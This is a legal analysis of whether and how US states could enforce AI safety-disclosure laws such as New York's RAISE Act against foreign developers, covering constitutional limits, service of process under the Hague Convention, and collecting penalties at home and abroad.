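A state whose courts have jurisdiction can probably win a case against a foreign developer, but it will struggle to collect a penalty unless the developer has money or paying customers in the United States. Federal control of foreign affairs is unlikely to block state laws that treat American and Chinese developers alike. But serving court papers in China is slow, and a Chinese court would almost certainly refuse to make a company there pay a fine to New York.

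### Do the laws interfere with foreign trade?

The Supreme Court applies the dormant Commerce Clause more strictly when a state law affects trade with other countries. Los Angeles County taxed Japanese companies' shipping containers that passed briefly through its ports, although Japan already taxed them in full. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Court struck down the tax because it led to double taxation and kept the federal government from speaking "with one voice" on foreign trade.

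*Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994) made the one-voice argument much harder to win. California used a formula to assign itself a share of a British banking group's worldwide income, then taxed that share. Foreign governments protested, and federal officials sometimes took their side. The Court upheld the tax because Congress had known about the method for years without banning it, and the officials' letters and briefs did not have the force of law.

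The three AI laws would probably survive a similar challenge. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to drop a moratorium on state AI laws resembles the evidence that helped California in *Barclays*, although it did not endorse suing Chinese companies. Paperwork is also less likely than a tax to burden a company twice. A company in Paris, for example, could publish one framework that satisfies both European law and all three states.

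A foreign developer would have a better argument against paying its share of the regulator's costs if New York split those costs among developers in proportion to their worldwide revenue. In *Barclays*, California counted worldwide income but taxed only the part it attributed to business in the state. If New York skipped that second step, a developer in Hangzhou would pay New York based on sales in China.

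The RAISE Act could also conflict with foreign law. The New York State Senate's text lets a developer redact information to comply with "any federal or state law", but does not mention foreign law. If the Chinese government forbade Alibaba to publish its models' weaknesses, Alibaba might have to break either Chinese law or New York's. It could try to use the separate exceptions for trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, which may cover much of the same information.

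### Do they interfere with foreign policy?

Courts have sometimes struck down state laws for interfering with foreign policy even when no federal statute forbade them. Oregon let people abroad inherit from Oregonians only if their country gave Americans similar rights and would not confiscate the money. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), which concerned heirs in East Germany, the Supreme Court struck down the rule because it led Oregon courts to pass judgment on communist governments.

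*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) concerned a Massachusetts law that restricted state agencies' purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Congress then passed its own sanctions and let the President adjust them. The Supreme Court unanimously held the state law invalid because it weakened the President's bargaining position, even though Massachusetts and Congress both wanted Burma to change.

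*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to the AI laws because it concerned disclosure. California required insurers to publish details of policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and victims' families make claims. The President had agreed with Germany to handle those claims through a voluntary process. The Court struck down the California law by five votes to four because it conflicted with the President's foreign policy.

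If a US President agreed with China on how the two countries' laboratories should share safety information, a Chinese developer could cite *Garamendi* to argue that California may not demand more. The outcome would be uncertain, because in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court described decisions like *Garamendi* as covering a narrow set of agreements that settle legal claims.

### Montana's TikTok ban

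The most relevant recent case is Montana's 2023 law banning TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, from operating in the state. TikTok or an app store could owe $10,000 each time someone in Montana opened the app or a store offered it for download. The ban would end if ByteDance sold TikTok to a company from a country that the federal government did not designate a foreign adversary.

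In *Alario v. Knudsen* (2023), Judge Donald Molloy of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana blocked the state's TikTok ban a month before it was due to take effect. He found that the ban probably violated free speech rights, interfered with foreign affairs and broke the Commerce Clause. On foreign affairs, he asked whether the law seriously addressed a traditional state responsibility and whether it intruded on federal power.

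Montana said its TikTok law was meant to protect consumers. Judge Molloy did not believe that was the real purpose, because the legislature had accused China of espionage in the law's preamble and the state's Attorney General had told legislators that China was using TikTok as an "initial salvo" in a coming war. The legislature had also passed a general data-privacy law in the same session, so it knew how to protect consumers without singling out one company.

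He also found that Montana's law probably conflicted with a federal statute under which the government was negotiating with ByteDance over TikTok. On the Commerce Clause, he held that Montana had openly discriminated against commerce with China, an argument the state had barely answered. Conley (2024), in *TikTok v. Montana*, places that part of the ruling under the foreign Commerce Clause.

No appeals court reviewed the decision. KPAX, a Montana television station, reported that TikTok announced a new joint venture in January 2026 with ByteDance as a minority owner, and that both sides then agreed the ban was void. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot on 1 September 2026, according to the Knight Institute's *Alario v. Knudsen* page. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's preliminary view, which other judges can reject.

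### Why a neutral law is safer

Judge Molloy stressed that Montana's ban was not "a neutral law of general application". The three AI laws are neutral in that sense. They name no country or company, apply the same thresholds to developers in San Francisco and Hangzhou, and would still bind a Chinese-owned developer after its sale to an American owner.

A Chinese developer could still argue that the laws deal with national security, a federal responsibility, though the argument would probably fail. The laws' definition of catastrophic risk does include help with nuclear and biological weapons, and the frameworks must cover protection against the theft of model weights. Judge Molloy also wrote that stopping a perceived national security threat could not count as an important state interest. But states have always tried to prevent mass deaths within their borders, whatever the cause, and a published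 safety framework contains no opinion about China.

Even a state law aimed at China can survive a court challenge if it mainly requires paperwork. A Florida law restricts property purchases by people who live in seven countries, including China, and makes some foreign owners register their property. In *Shen v. Simpson* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit refused to block the registration rule and a related affidavit rule. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *No Injunction Against Florida Alien Ownership Law*, the court distinguished *Crosby* because these two rules did not prohibit any transaction. One judge dissented, and the court did not decide whether the purchase restrictions were valid, because none of the plaintiffs had standing to challenge them.

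Courts do not all agree. In *Eagle v. Ward* (2024), a federal judge in Arkansas found that a cryptocurrency-mining company would probably win its challenge to two state laws on foreign ownership. The Eighth Circuit heard the state's appeal in January 2026, according to KTLO's *Federal Appeals Court weighs Arkansas laws on foreign land ownership* (2026). Neither dispute directly threatens the AI laws, which apply regardless of nationality.

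How a state enforces a neutral law could matter more than how the law is written. The statute in *Zschernig* did not name East Germany, and the problem was how judges applied it. If New York's Attorney General sued Alibaba for a missing disclosure statement, ignored the same violation by an American company, and announced the suit as a blow against the Chinese Communist Party, Alibaba's lawyers would cite the announcement in court. It would be wiser for the Attorney General to present the case as a disclosure violation.

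### Delivering the lawsuit

A court cannot bind a defendant until the state has formally delivered the court papers, a step called service of process. To serve a company in China, the state normally has to use the Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty that both the US and China have joined. The state must send the papers, translated into Chinese, to China's designated authority, which arranges delivery. That can take a year or more. The treaty also allows service by post unless the receiving country objects, and China has objected.

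Serving a developer by email would be faster, but federal appeals courts have barred it in most cases. Smart Study, the Korean company behind "Baby Shark", sued 58 Chinese companies in New York over counterfeit goods and served them by email. In December 2025 the Second Circuit held that the Hague Service Convention forbids serving defendants in China this way, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Second Circuit Holds Hague Service Convention Prohibits Email Service on Chinese Defendants*. The Seventh Circuit reached the same result in 2026 in *Kangol v. Hangzhou Chuanyue Silk*. The treaty does not apply if the defendant's address is unknown, but a state is unlikely to be able to use that exception against a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

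A subsidiary in the United States can make service much easier. In *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988), a man whose parents had died in a car crash in Illinois sued the German carmaker and served the papers on its American subsidiary, which Illinois law treated as the carmaker's agent for service. The US Supreme Court held that the treaty did not apply because service was complete without sending anything abroad. California law can also allow service through a subsidiary, as in *Yamaha Motor v. Superior Court* (2009), where a state appeals court let a plaintiff serve the Japanese parent company this way.

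Serving papers on a subsidiary does not give the court jurisdiction over the parent. New York could make service easier through the disclosure statement that developers file. The RAISE Act requires the developer to name three contacts for inquiries, but does not make them its agents for receiving lawsuits. The new office could ask for the name of such an agent in New York, because the act lets it decide what other information the statement must contain. That would help against a foreign developer that registered and later stopped complying, but not against one that never registered.

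If the developer has no subsidiary or agent in the United States, the state has to send the papers to China and wait. If China doesn't respond, the treaty still lets a court enter a default judgment (a judgment against a defendant that never appeared), provided at least six months have passed and the state has tried to get confirmation of delivery. China may also refuse to deliver the papers if it thinks doing so would infringe its sovereignty or security. A formal refusal would be a bigger problem for the state, because the six-month rule applies only if no certificate of any kind has come back.

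China might also say that the treaty does not cover the case, because it applies to "civil or commercial" matters and many countries do not count a government's suit for a penalty as civil. American lawyers generally treat any case that isn't criminal as civil. If an American court accepted China's view, the treaty's ban on email would no longer apply, so the objection could help the state.

Mistral would be much easier to serve than a developer in Hangzhou because France has not objected to service by post. In *Water Splash v. Menon* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the Hague Service Convention permits service by post if the receiving country has not objected and the law of the court hearing the case allows it.

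A default would make it easier for the state to prove how much computing power a developer used. The training records are probably in China, where a 2021 data law forbids companies from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. But when a defendant doesn't appear, courts usually require less proof and may accept the state's expert estimate. A developer that appeared later could try to have the judgment set aside, and its best ground would be a mistake in serving the papers.

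### Would a foreign court collect the penalty?

Courts rarely collect another country's fines. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". California and New York have both adopted a uniform law on foreign money judgments that does not cover fines or other penalties. If a Chinese regulator fined OpenAI, it could not use that law to collect the fine in San Francisco.

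China enforces some American judgments between private parties. In 2017 the Wuhan Intermediate People's Court recognized a California judgment in a dispute over the sale of company shares. The United States and China have no treaty on judgments, so the court relied on reciprocity, because a federal court in California had enforced a Chinese judgment over a helicopter crash. A Chinese court can refuse if the defendant was not properly summoned or if the judgment would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. New York's penalty for a missing disclosure statement would face those objections, as well as the general rule that courts do not collect foreign fines.

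Missouri's case against China shows that a large judgment can be worth little. The state sued in 2020 over the Covid pandemic. In March 2025 a federal judge entered a default judgment of more than $24 billion against China and eight other Chinese defendants for hoarding protective equipment. Missouri's expert had estimated a loss of more than $8 billion in tax revenue, and antitrust law tripled the amount.

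Missouri does not appear to have collected any of the judgment. In November 2025 the state asked the US State Department to deliver the judgment to six of the nine defendants. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) suggests that Missouri may have left out the other three because it had originally served them by email. The Missouri Attorney General's Office said it would be able to begin seizing "Chinese-owned assets" once a federal court confirmed that it had met all the requirements. But according to the blog, Missouri can seize only the defendants' own property, and a federal law on foreign governments almost certainly protects what they own in the United States. China says it does not recognize the ruling, according to Fortune (2025).

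The case has also led to retaliation. The Wuhan court that once recognized a California judgment has accepted a defamation suit against Missouri and three of its current and former attorneys general. The plaintiffs, who include the city government and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, want an apology and about $53 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026). Experts quoted by the Salina Post (2025) thought the Chinese suit made Missouri even less likely to collect and could put American assets abroad at risk.

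A private AI developer has no sovereign immunity, so it would be an easier target than the Chinese government. If Alibaba lost a case to New York and had money in a bank there, the state could take that money. But a creditor can still seize only the defendant's property, so New York could not collect Moonshot's penalty from Alibaba just because Alibaba owned some of Moonshot's shares, or from another company just because it was Chinese.

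### Would another state collect it?

A foreign developer may have money in the United States but none in the state that sued it. If New York won a penalty against a Hangzhou laboratory whose only American bank account was in Seattle, New York would need a Washington State court's help to collect. That court might not have to help, because the duty to honor other states' judgments has an old exception for penalties.

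The facts of *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888) closely resemble a case that could arise under the AI laws. Wisconsin had won penalties in its own courts against a Louisiana insurer for failing to file reports with Wisconsin's insurance commissioner. It then asked the US Supreme Court to enforce the judgment. The Court refused, holding that it would not enforce one state's penal laws against a company from another.

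*Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) set the test for what counts as a penalty. Under a New York law, directors who signed false statements about their company's capital were personally liable for its debts. Huntington, a creditor, won a judgment under that law in New York and tried to collect from Attrill's property in Maryland. The Maryland courts refused, calling the law penal. The US Supreme Court reversed because the money would compensate a private creditor, not punish a wrong against the public.

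A civil penalty for failing to publish a safety framework would almost certainly count as penal, because the state collects the money, nobody has to prove a loss, and the amount depends on how serious the violation was. Calling it "civil" may not change that. In *City of Oakland v. Desert Outdoor Advertising* (2011), the Nevada Supreme Court refused to enforce a California judgment that imposed civil penalties over an unlawful billboard. Washington's courts could still choose to enforce a New York penalty, but the Constitution probably would not require them to.

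The developer's unpaid share of the regulator's costs would be easier to collect than a penalty. In *Milwaukee County v. M.E. White* (1935), the Supreme Court held that states must honor one another's judgments for unpaid taxes. A cost share looks more like a tax or a debt than a punishment, so New York should ask the court to list it separately from any penalty.

The exception also makes it easier for some states than others to act against the same developer. If a Hangzhou laboratory keeps all its American money in San Francisco, California could collect its own penalty there directly, while New York would have to persuade a California court to help it collect.

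### What a year without filing costs

The RAISE Act's penalty for a missing disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The maximum penalty the Attorney General can seek for violating the act's main duties is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, so four violations could total $10 million.

| Developer's yearly revenue | $365,000 as a share of revenue | Time it takes to earn $365,000 | $10 million as a share of revenue |
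|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.073% | 6.4 hours | 2% |
| $2 billion | 0.018% | 1.6 hours | 0.5% |
| $100 billion | 0.0004% | 2 minutes | 0.01% |

Alibaba belongs in the bottom row. Even a developer just over the $500 million threshold would earn back the daily penalty within a working day. Not filing could be cheaper for a company that expected New York never to collect. If the company's share of the office's costs were $3 million, as in the earlier example with two developers, filing would cost about eight times the yearly penalty. The office can also demand the unpaid share, but that matters only if it can collect.

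The daily penalty would also be too small to justify the cost of a long international lawsuit. An attorney general would be more likely to sue a foreign developer to get a court order, to deter others, or because something serious had happened.

### Money and business inside the United States

Payments from American customers may be the easiest property for a state to seize. Once it has a valid judgment, a state can usually ask a court to order anyone who owes the defendant money to pay the state instead (garnishment). If a California company owed a Hangzhou laboratory $200,000 for model access, California could try to take that money before it left the country. It could try the same with subscription income that an app store had collected but not yet passed on.

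In *Kangol*, a hat brand used a default judgment to garnish money from a Chinese seller's Amazon account. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Limits Email Service on Foreign Defendants*, the seller had negotiated after the first email but did not appear in court until it had lost the money, when it asked the judge to cancel the judgment. The Seventh Circuit sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether email service had been valid. Garnishment can therefore bring a foreign company into court quickly, but a state that serves its papers improperly may have to return the money.

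Money in foreign bank accounts is harder to reach. In *Motorola Credit v. Standard Chartered Bank* (2014), New York's highest court held that serving an order on a bank's New York branch does not freeze accounts at its foreign branches. New York therefore could not use a Chinese bank's Manhattan office to freeze Alibaba's account in Shanghai. The state also could not seize Alibaba's shares on the New York Stock Exchange for the company's debt, because those shares belong to investors.

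A state normally cannot take money from **an American subsidiary** to pay its parent's penalty. However, the parent owns its shares in the subsidiary, and a court could order their sale. For a Delaware subsidiary, that would probably require help from a Delaware court, and the exception for penalties could again prevent it. The threat of a sale might still persuade a parent with a valuable American business to settle.

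**App stores** would give a state strong leverage over a developer abroad, because Apple and Google control how most people install apps on their phones. Montana tried to use that leverage by fining the stores. None of the three AI laws fines app stores or requires them to check whether a developer has published a framework.

A state could ask a court to order the developer to stop selling in New York and then show Apple the order. Such an order can bind people who knowingly help the developer violate it, but courts are cautious about applying that rule to platforms. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), the Seventh Circuit refused to make a website remove defamatory posts under an order against the people who wrote them, because the site had done nothing to help those people since the order. The state would have a somewhat better case against Apple if it kept processing new subscriptions,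 since that would help the developer keep selling. Apple might also remove the app voluntarily.

Officials have to be careful how they ask. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that the former head of New York's Department of Financial Services had threatened insurers with enforcement to make them cut ties with the NRA because of its views. That department now contains the RAISE Act's office. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim go forward. New York can tell Apple that a developer has not filed, but it should not threaten Apple with an unrelated investigation, especially if the developer could argue that the state dislikes its model's output.

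**Cloud hosts** give a state less leverage when they run open weights. The Seattle company that downloaded a Hangzhou laboratory's model for free owes the laboratory nothing, so a state has no payment to seize. The company also probably has no duties of its own under the three laws. If it had agreed to share its revenue with the laboratory, a state with a judgment could try to take those payments.

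**Customers** do not have to stop using a model because its developer has ignored the law, but New York can influence some of them. Its Department of Financial Services also supervises banks and insurers, and its cybersecurity rules already require them to manage risks from outside suppliers. The department could recommend that they check the RAISE Act's public list of registered developers before using a frontier model. A ban on using models from unregistered developers would be easier to challenge, because the act does not require users to avoid them.

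A state also has more freedom when it chooses what to buy for itself. Judge Molloy noted that nobody in the TikTok case objected to the governor's ban of the app from Montana's own computers. New York banned DeepSeek from state devices in February 2025. A rule that agencies may use frontier models only from registered developers would apply to developers from every country and be easier to defend than the Burma law in *Crosby*. None of the three AI laws contains such a rule, so a governor or legislature would have to add it.

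### What the federal government can do

The federal government has powers that the Constitution or federal law denies to the states. It can restrict exports of advanced chips, for example. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on a list that limits its access to American technology. The department can also ban information technology from companies linked to foreign adversaries. In 2024 it used that power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States.

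In 2024 Congress also did nationally what Montana had tried to do alone, barring app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The Congressional Research Service's *Montana's TikTok Ban Goes Before the Ninth Circuit* recounts that the Supreme Court upheld the federal law on 17 January 2025. Chan (2024) had argued that TikTok's victory in Montana was a bad sign for its challenge to a federal ban. The national security interest that counted against Montana helped the federal government defend its law.

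That law could cover other apps from companies in countries such as China, but it probably would not cover an ordinary chatbot, because its general definition requires that users can see content created by other users. The President's emergency economic powers also have an exception for "informational materials", which blocked an attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. A laboratory that published open weights could argue that the weights fall under this exception, but the argument is untested.

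None of these federal tools would make a foreign developer write a safety framework for California. A trade restriction might remove the developer's paid service from the American market, but people who had downloaded its weights could keep using them, and the state still would not have received a report. States can still ask for federal help. The RAISE Act lets members of the public file incident reports too, and lets New York's office pass reports to other government bodies. Federal officials could therefore learn of a dangerous incident involving a foreign model even if its developer never registered.
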